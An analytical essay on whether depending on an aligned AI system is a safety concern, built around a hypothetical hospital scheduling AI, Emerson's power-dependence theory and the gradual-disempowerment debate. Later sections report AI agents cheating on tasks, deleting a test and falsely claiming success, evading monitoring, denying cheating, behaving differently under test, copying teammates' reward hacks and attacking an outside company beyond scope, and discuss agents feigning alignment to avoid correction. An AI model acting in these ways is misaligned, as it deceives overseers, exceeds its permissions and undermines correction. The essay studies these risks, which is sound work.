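# Whether human dependence on an aligned AI system is a safety concern

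## What it means to depend on an AI system, and what "aligned" can mean

People depend on an AI system when they want something it provides and cannot easily get it elsewhere. Researchers in AI safety study how such systems could cause serious harm, and much of their work concerns alignment, which means making a system's aims and conduct match what the people concerned want. An "aim" here means whatever training has disposed the system to bring about, and does not imply feelings or consciousness. Some hold that heavy dependence is harmless as long as the system is aligned. Others hold that it is dangerous even then, because people who cannot do without a system may be unable to correct a flaw they discover later.

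Suppose a regional hospital network uses one AI system to triage incoming patients (sort them by urgency), schedule its operating theatres and order drugs. The system has done all this well for several years, nobody has found anything wrong with it, and the network has laid off its human schedulers. The question is whether the network has a safety problem anyway.

The network is invented, but parts of it exist. At Sheba Medical Center, Israel's largest hospital, an AI avatar may be the first to take a patient's history in the emergency room, and a physician signs off on every recommendation. According to KFF's *Building the AI Hospital* (2026), Sheba is creating what could become the first fully AI-based hospital by 2030. Pennic (2026), in *Opmed and Mayo Clinic Unveil Multimodal AI Platform at ACC.26*, reports that a scheduling platform for heart and vascular surgery halves scheduling errors,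 though that figure comes from a product launch. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, open with a nurse who spends a week looking for someone on staff who can override the AI system that sets her shifts, and finds no one. She is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Stakes and alternatives

A useful definition of dependence comes from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, was writing about people and groups, such as playmates, couples, and home builders and their lenders. He defined A's dependence on B as rising with how much A has invested in goals that B helps A reach, and falling with how easily A can reach those goals outside the relation. Emerson left the exact form of the function to experiment, so the definition gives the direction in which dependence changes but not the amount.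 He also took into account how hard the alternatives are to reach. An employee who could take another job down the road depends less on the present employer than one who would have to travel a long way for it.

The hospital network's stake is very high, but it was just as high when people did the scheduling. While the schedulers were still in the building, the network could have gone back to them within a day or so. It lost that option the day they left, so its dependence on the AI system jumped even though the software had not changed.

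Emerson's second claim ties dependence to power. He defined the power of one party over another as the amount of resistance it could potentially overcome, and he set this equal to the other party's dependence:

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

Power in this sense is a property of the relation between two parties, so it can't be determined by examining only one of them. In Emerson's example, two children have only each other to play with until a third moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The befriended child now has two possible playmates while the other still has one, and Emerson predicts that the child with two will slowly come to dominate the games. Bozzo and Franceschet (2018), in *A theory on power in networks*, make the same point with chains of traders who can each deal with only one neighbour at a time. In the chain A–B–C, B is strong because A and C have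 nobody else to trade with. Adding a trader D on the far side of C makes B weaker, even though B's own links are unchanged. By the same logic, the hospital AI's power over the network, in Emerson's sense, can grow while its own options stay the same.

Scheduling software can have power over a hospital network in Emerson's sense. He meant a potential, which shows only when one side makes a demand that the other resists, and on an ordinary day the software does nothing that anyone wants to resist. But suppose an update leads it to order drugs from a single expensive supplier, or the company that sells it triples the price, and the network objects. The power is how much the network will put up with before it switches the software off, and that power existed before the dispute.

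Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, separates "power to", the ability to get things done, from "power over", the ability to shape what happens to somebody else. The hospital system gives the network more power to treat patients, and as the network comes to depend on it, somebody or something gains power over the network. Who holds that power depends on who controls the system. Lazar argues that it belongs to the people who design or deploy the system if they effectively control it. If the system's behaviour comes from its own learning and it runs at a speed and scale beyond their effective control, then perhaps the system itself exercises the power. The hospital could easily be a mixed case, because the vendor sets the price but nobody at the vendor decides which patient is treated first.

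Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's theory to people and AI systems that keep long records of them. They argue that the imbalance of power exists even when the AI is benevolent and never abuses its advantage. This follows from Emerson's definition, which depends on the stake and the alternatives, not on anyone's intentions. It does not follow that the imbalance is dangerous or that it wrongs anybody, though philosophers who object to domination (being subject to another's power to interfere at will) would say it does wrong people.

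Emerson also listed the ways an unequal relation can become more balanced. The weaker party can come to want the thing less, or find another source for it. The stronger party can acquire a bigger stake in the relation, or lose its own alternatives, typically because the weaker parties band together. The hospital cannot want triage less. It could offer the vendor a more valuable contract or bargain jointly with other hospital networks, and either might restrain the vendor's prices, but neither does much about a software fault the vendor doesn't know about. For that kind of problem, the hospital's remaining option is to find another source.

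### Relying on a system without depending on it

Reliance differs from dependence, although people often use the words interchangeably. To rely on something is to use it and count on it, whether or not one could manage without it. A neighbouring hospital network might use the same AI system for the same work but keep trained schedulers on call, who draw up the theatre lists by hand often enough to stay in practice. On a normal day, patients would notice no difference between the two networks. Both rely on the system for every list, and a survey of usage would give identical results, but only the network that let its schedulers go depends on it heavily.

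The on-call schedulers make the difference because they are a viable alternative, meaning another way of getting the same function that is good enough, available soon enough and bearable in cost. An alternative that fails any of these conditions is not viable. Examples are a binder of old procedures that nobody has opened in years and a rival product that takes two years to install.

The time needed to change supplier was central to a dispute in England. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) describes a data platform that a consortium led by the US company Palantir supplies to the National Health Service for tasks such as scheduling appointments and assessing demand. The platform is not an AI system as such, but dependence on it works the same way. Ministers could have ended the contract early in 2027. According to a Financial Times report relayed in Novara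 Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), a review concluded that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive. The contract will now run to 2029, and a new tender will start in late 2027, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026).

Campaigners thought the review had the wrong deadline. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, points out that the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support if the NHS ends it, so the NHS did not need a replacement within four months. If Hegarty is right, the NHS was less dependent than the review assumed, even though the technology was the same. But Palantir itself would provide the support, which would help a customer leaving over price or politics much more than one who had found something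 wrong with the platform.

Among individual users, reliance and dependence often occur together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use of AI chatbots, treats them as a single category. Its severe cases include people who consulted the AI compulsively in every major area of life, dismissed therapy or family as no help, and became distressed about message limits. The constant consulting is reliance, while dismissing other help is closer to dependence because it removes alternatives, or at least keeps the user from considering them. Most of the users still had some support elsewhere, so by Emerson's definition they were less dependent than equally heavy users who had none.

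### Three things "aligned" can mean

Deciding whether dependence on an aligned system is a safety concern requires first defining "aligned". The word can mean at least three things, and each gives a different answer to the hospital's question.

A system is aligned in fact if its aims and conduct match what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone can show it. If the hospital system is aligned in fact, its aims and conduct need no correction today, and depending on it adds no danger from either. A power cut or a cyberattack would still hurt the dependent network more than its neighbour, but depending on lifts and refrigerators carries the same kind of risk.

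A system is aligned on the evidence if the tests and the record so far support the belief that it is aligned, though that belief may be wrong. The hospital's board, like everyone else deciding whether to keep human schedulers, has only evidence to go on. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives a general reason for doubt, which is that programmers become less and less likely to specify goals perfectly on the first try as those goals grow more complex. It also describes a worse possibility, in which an agent has the wrong goal and is capable enough to understand that its programmers would change it. Such an agent has an incentive to behave as they wish until it is powerful enough to avoid correction.

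A good record is weak evidence against that second possibility. By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence,

odds of aligned after the record = odds before × P(good record if aligned) ÷ P(good record if biding its time)

Both probabilities on the right are close to one, so the fraction is too, and years of good theatre lists barely change the odds. Soares and colleagues were reasoning about idealised agents, and nothing in the example shows that the hospital's software resembles them. The record is good evidence against more ordinary faults, because a system that regularly confused two drugs would have shown it by now. But the record cannot cover situations that have not come up yet.

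That leads to the third sense. A system is lastingly aligned if it is aligned in fact and stays so through retraining, new circumstances and changes of owner. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists three ways in which a goal can prove wrong after deployment, and each has a version in the hospital:

- The developers made a mistake in specifying the goal. The hospital system might have learned to keep average waiting times short, which it achieves by putting quick operations ahead of long ones. It was never aligned in fact, and it took time for anyone to notice.
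- The goal was specified correctly, but the system generalises badly from its training when conditions change. An epidemic fills the wards with patients unlike any it has seen, and its triage goes astray.
- The developers' own preferences change. The board decides that patients from remote districts have waited too long and should get priority. The software is doing precisely what it did last year, and that is no longer what people want.

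The last of these is easy to overlook because nothing has broken. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that an AI behaving as intended could cause the change itself, for instance by helping moral philosophers make progress. A system can therefore actually be aligned this year and still need correcting next year, even if it has no defect.

If the hospital system is lastingly aligned, its aims and conduct will never need correcting, so dependence on it is harmless in that respect, almost by definition. If it is in fact aligned, but only for now, dependence is harmless for now. If we know only that the evidence suggests it is aligned, the danger depends on how likely the evidence is to be misleading and how much worse dependence would make the result. So a person who calls dependence on an aligned system harmless and a person who calls it dangerous may not disagree, if one means a system that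 is lastingly aligned and the other means one that the board's test results suggest is aligned.

### Making harm likelier, and making it worse

"Safety concern" is also ambiguous. Something can be a safety concern because it makes harm more likely, as bald tyres do, or because it makes harm worse or longer-lasting once something has gone wrong, as a locked fire exit does.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw a finer version of this distinction for very large disasters. They separate the initial failure, its spread, the failure of whatever barrier should have stopped it, and the loss of any realistic way to recover. They argue that each step needs its own explanation, and that evidence for one does not automatically support the rest. On their account, handing work over to AI does not by itself mean permanent loss of human control, since people may keep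 their decision rights and replacement options. But they list human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

Dependence looks mostly like a locked exit. Some invented numbers show how much that can matter. Say that in any given year there is a 1% chance that the hospital system develops a fault that harms two patients a day until somebody takes over its work. The network with schedulers on call needs two days, so a fault harms four patients, and the expected toll is 0.04 patients a year. The network without them needs 120 days to hire and train people. A fault there harms 240 patients, and the expected toll is 2.4 a year, sixty times as many, from the same software with the same chance of failing. (Switching the system off at once would not rescue the second network, because cancelled operations harm patients too.)

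Dependence can reduce one kind of concern while increasing the other. If the on-call schedulers sometimes overrule a correct list and cause faults, letting them go might halve the yearly chance of a fault. The dependent network's expected toll would then be 1.2 patients a year, still thirty times its neighbour's. But if the schedulers' interference harmed three patients in an ordinary year, the network that dismissed them would do better on average, though a bad year would still be much worse for it. Dependence might also raise the chance of harm, if staff who no longer do a job stop noticing when the system does it badly, or if a vendor tests its updates less carefully because its customers cannot leave.

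A system is corrigible if it is disposed to accept and assist human attempts to correct, modify or shut it down. Soares and colleagues also set out formal requirements for this property. A corrigible hospital system would let the board switch it off and would not mislead the board to prevent this, but its corrigibility would not ensure that anyone at the hospital could draw up the next day's theatre list.

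## The view that dependence matters only when interests diverge

Someone who sees no safety problem in the hospital network's dependence can defend that position with a short argument:

1. Power over people harms them only if somebody uses it against their interests.
2. An aligned AI system will not use its power against the interests of the people it is aligned with.
3. So dependence on an aligned AI system does people no harm, however much power it creates.

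The divergence view holds that dependence on an AI is dangerous only if its interests or aims diverge from those of the people who depend on it. Its defenders can accept everything in Emerson's account of power, including that the network gave up a great deal of power when the schedulers left, and still ask what harm that power would do. A patient under general anaesthetic is almost completely in the surgeon's power, and most patients care only whether the surgeon is competent and means well.

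Philosophers who object to domination deny that unused power is harmless. Most of the dispute over AI, though, has been about whether an aligned system would turn its power against the people who depend on it.

### What people gain by depending on others

Dependence can also make people better off. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin workshop where ten men split about eighteen steps between them and made upwards of 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought that none of them could have made twenty a day alone. They became that productive by giving up self-sufficiency. A man who draws wire all day doesn't grow wheat, so he depends on farmers he has never met. By Emerson's definition his dependence has risen, because he has lost the alternative of growing his own food, but he eats better than he would if he had to grow it.

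Refusing a more competent helper can also get people hurt. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. A city that banned these taxis to keep its residents in practice at driving would be accepting more injury crashes.

The Waymo figures support using a better driver, but they don't show that a city should let its alternatives disappear. It could license the taxis and still keep enough human drivers to get people to work if the fleet had to stop. The neighbouring hospital network similarly keeps schedulers on call. Their salaries could have paid for nurses, but the network loses much less this way than it would by refusing the system. Skorburg also contrasts Waymo's cars with today's AI agents, whose reliability lags far behind their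 capabilities. The case for accepting a more competent helper applies to those agents only where they really are more competent.

Smith's example also differs from dependence on AI because the dependence is mutual. The wire-drawer needs the farmer, and the farmer needs pins, or at least customers, so each has a reason to treat the other decently. A person who depends on an AI system may have nothing that the system or its owner needs.

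### Davidson's case for handing decisions to aligned AI

The fullest recent statement of this view is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* by Tom Davidson, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, who describes it as very rough notes. He was responding to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system setting out to seize it.

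Davidson objects that Kulveit and colleagues seem to treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better in all these respects. He argues that handing over decisions could even increase people's effective control, because more of what they want would happen. He compares letting humans keep the big decisions with letting a ten-year-old make them, and says that refusing to hand control to an aligned AI "could be a grave mistake".

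A loss of power also doesn't have to be a loss overall. Matthew Barnett, commenting under Kulveit's forum post of the paper (2025), points out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy declined with the industrial revolution, and people don't generally regard that as a bad thing. Barnett suggests that a gradual and peaceful human decline could also be good from an impartial point of view. But the divergence view is about how the people who depend on AI will fare, and a change can be good impartially without being good for them, just as the industrial revolution could be good for the world without being good for the aristocracy.

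Davidson also thinks that gradual problems can wait. If an AI system is about to seize power, or a group of people is about to stage a coup with AI's help, it may be too late to resist by the time anyone can see it coming, so work on those risks is urgent. With a slow loss of influence, people will have years to watch it happen, will understand it far better than anyone does today, and can use powerful AI to help deal with it. They would also all have a strong incentive to stop the loss if it ever threatened everybody.

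Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives some support to this. He criticises gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, for counting only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out resistance, conflict and collective action. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them and react, but he expects the reaction to include major social conflict rather than an orderly repair, and he lists lock-in among the likely mechanisms. His argument supports the claim that people will respond much more than the claim that their response will work.

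Davidson accepts that all humans could lose their influence even if the technical problem of alignment is solved. He guesses, without offering a calculation, that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Someone who put the chance of those other outcomes at 20% would then put this one at 2%, which is not small for a risk to all of humanity. Extreme concentration of power would also leave most people with little influence.

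### When institutions stop needing people

Even if an aligned system won't use its power against people, dependence on it also gives power to the companies and governments that run it, as Lazar's account of who holds algorithmic power implies. Kulveit and colleagues locate the danger in these institutions.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions have also needed people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and generally cooperate, so an institution that treated people too badly tended to suffer for it. This second influence is easy to miss because every society has had it. In this argument, an institution's interests are whatever keeps it funded and running. If AI can do what people did, those interests can diverge from people's, even if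 nobody has programmed any AI system to harm anyone.

In the economy, the change begins with wages. Companies pay people for the labour they need, and people spend the money, which gives companies a reason to make food, houses and hip replacements. When machines are cheaper and better at nearly all jobs, wages shrink, and ordinary people direct a smaller share of spending. Companies then serve whatever demand remains, such as other companies' demand for chips and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably while controlling a dwindling share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get what they need to live.

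States need people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and not too angry. One that depends on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxes AI companies and uses automated security forces has much less reason to care about its citizens' welfare or worry about such refusals. AI systems could also come to draft and interpret laws, leaving politicians nominally in charge of texts they could not have written and may not fully understand.

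Oil states offer a partial precedent. Economists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income from natural resources rather than on taxing its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states with little incentive to look after their people, and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in politics. These two countries suggest that a state that doesn't need its people's labour may still keep them comfortable after they have lost influence, at least for as long as the government keeps paying.

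Culture is the least obvious case. Until now, every culture has depended on people to survive, so a creed that required its followers to stop eating or having children tended to die out with them. Once AI systems can write the songs, run the discussions and keep people company, an idea can spread without benefiting its human followers. Davidson agrees, calling this a great point. Ideas that favour handing power to AI as fast as possible could spread particularly well, since they benefit the companies that sell it.

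This could happen even if every AI system serves its user faithfully. Suppose the hospital network is in a region that gets nearly all its tax revenue from data centres, and the regional government asks its budgeting assistant how to raise next year's revenue. Health spending used to partly pay for itself, because someone who got a hip replacement could go back to work and pay taxes. Now it doesn't, and the assistant correctly reports that a new power line would bring in more revenue than health spending. The government cuts the hospital's grant. The hospital's own system does the best it can with the smaller budget, while the vendor's pricing system correctly finds that the hospital cannot leave the vendor. Patients wait longer, but an engineer who examined the three systems would find that each did what its user wanted.

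The three domains also affect one another. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the conference version of the paper, gives the example of people who try to protect their economic position through the state. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use those profits to influence policy and public opinion, which then increases their profits. Decision-makers who resist the pressure lose out to those who don't. The paper's summary concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

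Zvi Mowshowitz takes the argument further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario even if developers align AI to its users, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. By October 2026, the idea had reached mainstream news. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, one researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

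### Capital, taxes, office and honest advice

Davidson's main replies are that humans will still own the capital and hold government office, and that they can tax whatever AI earns and ask truthful AI systems what is going on.

His reply about capital starts from the fact that income has to go to somebody. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, developers can cheaply run more copies, and competition between the copies will push their wages down towards the cost of the computing power they need, leaving them nothing to save. Some readers of the post doubted this, because companies also face competition and some still earn a surplus, reinvest it and build a lasting advantage.

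A hypothetical country of 100 people, ten of whom own all the capital, illustrates how much Davidson's point establishes. At first the country produces 100 units of income a year, of which 60 are wages shared equally and 40 are returns on capital. Then AI takes over all the work and output doubles.

| Income per person | People do the work | AI does the work | AI does the work, and the state shares out half the income equally |
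|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 90 without capital | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the 10 owners | 4.6 | 20 | 11 |
| Human share of all income | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row supports Davidson, since humans as a group never lose any of their income to machines. In the middle column, however, ninety people out of a hundred have lost all their income. The tax in the last column leaves all of them richer than they were when they worked, so it could be a very good outcome. But the ninety now live on a payment they have no way to insist on, whereas when they worked they could at least go on strike.

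Kulveit answered in a comment under Davidson's post that property and taxation both depend on a state to enforce them, so citizens would have to rely on the state more just when it has less reason to care about them. Davidson asked why they would rely on it any more than they do now, given that property already depends entirely on the state. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that a worker who loses his savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. In the last column of the table, ninety people are in the pensioner's position.

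Davidson had sketched a way round this in his notes. The state could use AI taxes to give everybody a sum of capital, and require by law that they invest it and live off the returns. That would help because people's income would not depend on a new political decision every year, though the law and the property rights would still need enforcing. *Token Taxes* urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. This counts against Davidson's advice to deal with problems as they emerge, because citizens will have the least bargaining power if they wait until their labour is worthless to ask for a share.

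Ordinary people may also have trouble buying the right assets. Kulveit notes that it is hard to hold a share of everything while the economy is changing radically, and his co-author added that most people in the United States and Canada had, at the time, no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Another commenter pointed out that the same rules would keep most AI systems out too, so they give AI no advantage over people. Davidson concluded that the rules favour the few humans who can legally invest.

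On culture, Davidson argues that people with money will still decide what to buy, and that those who consume things that are bad for them will visibly do worse, so fewer people will imitate them. Kulveit thinks this overlooks how largely culture forms people's tastes. He points to people in India and Pakistan with almost no money who run anonymous accounts that influence right-wing American discussion on Twitter, and even what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. This did not reassure Kulveit, since humans already own the companies that produce clickbait.

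A more hopeful commenter suggested that a little money might be enough. If AI makes engaging material very cheap, groups that favour human interests could fund 1% of it and make their share about as attractive as the other 99%, and people might prefer it.

Davidson relies heavily on his reply about truthful AI, which is meant to make up for weaknesses in his other replies. He argues that leaders who were about to lose control could ask their AI systems, which would tell them so. But this works only if people want the truth. One person who replied to the post observed that political leaders already regularly appoint bad advisers and listen to them. Davidson also tried to construct a scenario in which the advice fails even though alignment is solved. In it, customers prefer systems that flatter them, developers find that candid systems make the company look bad, and eventually the developers'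 own staff have no truthful system to consult. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still doubted it because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that habit might carry over to what they can't check. He also conceded that AI advisers might warn people adequately that they were all about to die, yet fail to warn them that the future was turning out much worse than it could have been.

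### All humans, or most of them

Much of the disagreement comes from not specifying who would lose power. Davidson accepts that states may stop serving citizens whose labour has no value, and that power may then collect in the hands of a few owners, executives and officials. He considers this an importantly different route to concentrated power from a coup, because nobody has to plan it. But he doubts that these few would lose power as well. There might be only a few dozen of them, in a couple of countries and a handful of companies, and they would have excellent advice and strong reasons to protect themselves. He finds it hard to see concretely how the presidents of the United States and China would end up powerless.

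Kulveit disputes the claim that dozens of people control a state or a large corporation. He says the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the organisation. Medieval English kings had a real say in customs duties and could spend the money. British officials still collect customs in the King's name, but he can no longer do either. If the American government's AI systems are aligned to the government as an institution, Kulveit expects humans to end up rubber-stamping the systems' output. If the systems are aligned to the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both citizens and the rest of the state to fight that.

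Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals, or why a system aligned to a state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. The history of monarchy doesn't clearly support Kulveit's view either. As another commenter pointed out, Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later monarchs gave up power peacefully. That looks more like an AI takeover in one country, followed by surrender in others, than like a quiet, gradual loss of power.

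Another co-author described how even powerful people might give up control. They could accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI has free use of whatever they leave. If enough people took such bargains, the rest would have to do the same to keep up.

The strength of that pressure would depend on how much it costs to stay in charge. Davidson argues that it need not cost anything, because an owner can let an AI system make as much money as possible without oversight and still own the proceeds. Suppose instead that staying in charge requires regular checks on the system, which slow an owner's growth so that each year she falls 2% further behind rivals who don't bother. After a century, she has about 13% of what she would have had if she had kept pace. A delay that cost her 10% only once would leave her with 90%. The co-author expects the trade-off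 between safety and performance to be severe, so that competition keeps people from using aligned systems even after somebody has worked out how to build them.

Davidson's replies make it fairly plausible that some humans would stay in power if AI systems were aligned with their owners, but most people who come to depend on AI will not be among them. This is a problem for the divergence view. A patient at the hospital gets little protection from a system perfectly aligned with the hospital's owner unless the owner has a reason to care about patients. Until now, part of that reason has been that institutions needed people.

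### What the argument needs

The argument is sound only under a strong definition of "aligned". Kulveit thinks people can still lose their influence if an aligned system is one that "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants without egregious mistakes. He accepts that the problem goes away if an aligned system carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The divergence view therefore requires systems to be aligned with the people who depend on them, not merely with whoever owns or operates them.

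The view also assumes that the alignment will last. People usually give up their alternatives for a long time, as the hospital network did when its schedulers took other jobs, so an assurance about the system's conduct this year is not enough. If there were a 1% chance each year that the system's conduct, or its owner's interests, diverged from the patients' interests, the chance of a divergence within fifty years would be about 40%. A flaw present from the start that testing missed would have the same effect sooner.

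Davidson gives a reason to expect lasting alignment, which is that partial alignment may be unstable. If AI systems are aligned well enough to do useful work on alignment, companies could use millions of them to improve it, and each generation would be better aligned than the last. If they are too badly aligned for that, the danger is the familiar one of misaligned AI. Either way, the partly aligned state in which people slowly lose influence would not persist. He adds, however, that it might persist if alignment gets harder as AI grows more capable, or if companies could align their systems to human interests but chose not to. The improvement he describes is also in the AI systems, whereas the divergence in the data-centre region came from the government's budget.

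He also objects to keeping humans in their roles "even once we have strong evidence of deep alignment". Strong evidence is the most a hospital board or a government could have, and it may well be enough to justify using a system widely. But to conclude that dependence on the system does no harm, the board or government would have to know that it is aligned with the people who depend on it and will stay aligned for as long as those people need it.

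## Misalignment discovered later and the cost of doing without the system

The hospital's board cannot be certain that its system is aligned with the patients and will stay that way. According to the correction view, this makes dependence dangerous even on a system believed to be aligned, because dependence removes the means of correcting a flaw found later. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

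1. People deciding whether to depend on an AI system know only that it is aligned on the evidence.
2. Some flaws come to light only after people have come to depend on the system.
3. People stop a flawed system only if carrying on would be worse than withdrawing it.
4. Dependence raises the cost of withdrawing it.
5. So people who depend on a system will put up with more flaws, and worse ones.

The argument holds even if everyone acts sensibly. Suppose the board finds a fault in its triage system and works out that cancelling operations for four months would hurt more patients than the fault does. The board is then right to leave the system running, though it may have been wrong to let the schedulers go in the first place.

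Sienicki and Sienicki describe this situation when they discuss why an off switch may not be enough. An organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to the machines but still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They don't think this is inevitable. Independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise and tested procedures for switching over all make an interruption less disruptive.

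### What the board can know

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI agents behave on safety tests. It includes the share of runs in which each agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Astra had the lowest rate and that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

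These figures don't give an error rate for triage or drug orders, but even the best agent did not score zero. Similar behaviour also occurs in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. In about 2% the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

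The board could ask the system whether it has ever done such a thing, but the answer might be unreliable. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). More testing before deployment might also miss the problem. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability or tendency could go undetected until a model is in service.

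Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that no finite set of observations can, in general, certify that a system is aligned across an unlimited range of inputs. This is a worst-case result, and Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Software that only schedules surgical operations into a fixed set of rooms and hours might be checkable, but a system that triages whichever patients arrive is closer to the open-ended case.

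This evidence supports the first premise well, but it doesn't show how likely the board's own system is to be misaligned. The wide gap between the best and worst agents also suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating.

### Five ways a flaw can appear later

Mistaken assessments, new circumstances and changed values have already come up as reasons why a system may need correcting later. Retraining and a change of owner bring the number to five:

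- The first assessment was mistaken, because the tests missed a flaw or the system behaved differently while being tested.
- The developer retrained the system. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right without making the answers any better. A hospital that installed such an update would see more persuasive explanations of the same theatre lists.
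- Circumstances changed. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
- The system got a new owner. A drug distributor might buy the vendor and adjust the software to favour its own products. The system would then do what its owner wanted, and the patients' interests would suffer.
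- People's values changed. When AI systems themselves cause the change, Großmann calls it "performative target shift". After ten years of triage by expected years of life saved, doctors might come to think of that as simply what triage means, and the board would then be judging the system by a standard that the system had helped to set.

New circumstances can include working with other AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on about 20,000 AI agents working in teams. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32%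 of those that had seen an empty record.

Something like this happened outside an experiment when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an investigation Großmann cites. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added "However task impossible, peers doing it." A hospital system that had behaved well on its own for years might also behave differently once the network connected it to its suppliers' ordering agents, and tests of the system by itself would not have shown this.

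### What the withdrawal cost does to the decision

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these premises fit together. Let p, the chance that the hospital's system is misaligned, be 0.05. If the system is misaligned, the board finds out after deciding whether to keep its schedulers. Continuing to use the system then costs h, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Withdrawing it costs W, which covers everything the network loses until a replacement works. Both costs are in millions of dollars and include harm to patients at whatever value the board puts on it.

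The board takes the cheaper course, so it keeps the flawed system running whenever h is less than W. This happens in W/100 of cases, at an average cost of W/2. In the remaining cases it withdraws the system and pays W. Before anyone knows whether there is a flaw, the expected loss is therefore

p × [(W/100) × (W/2) + (1 − W/100) × W] = p(W − W²/200)

If the network has trained schedulers on call, W might be 10, so the expected loss is 0.475 and the board leaves 10% of flawed systems running. Without the schedulers, W might be 80, which raises the expected loss to 2.4 and the share of flawed systems left running to 80%. Keeping the schedulers is therefore worth up to $1.925 million.

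The schedulers may be worth less. They are worth half as much if the board detects only half of all flaws, because nobody calls on them to replace a system that seems to be working. They would be worth nothing if every flaw were mild enough for both networks to tolerate. If p is zero, they are worth nothing as protection against misalignment, however large W is.

The divergence view is about the last case, where the two views agree completely. They disagree about what to do when p is small but unknown. If keeping the schedulers for the whole life of the system costs 4, it is worthwhile only if p is above about 10%. A board member who estimates from the evidence that p is 5% would therefore vote differently from one who estimates 15%, though both could accept every premise of the correction view.

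The formula also helps determine how good a backup has to be. Reducing W from 80 to 70 saves only 0.125, while reducing it from 20 to 10 saves 0.425. Lowering W helps only when the flaw is bad enough for the board to withdraw, and a heavily dependent board rarely withdraws. So a binder of emergency procedures that shortens a four-month gap by only a few days is worth little to a network with no other alternative.

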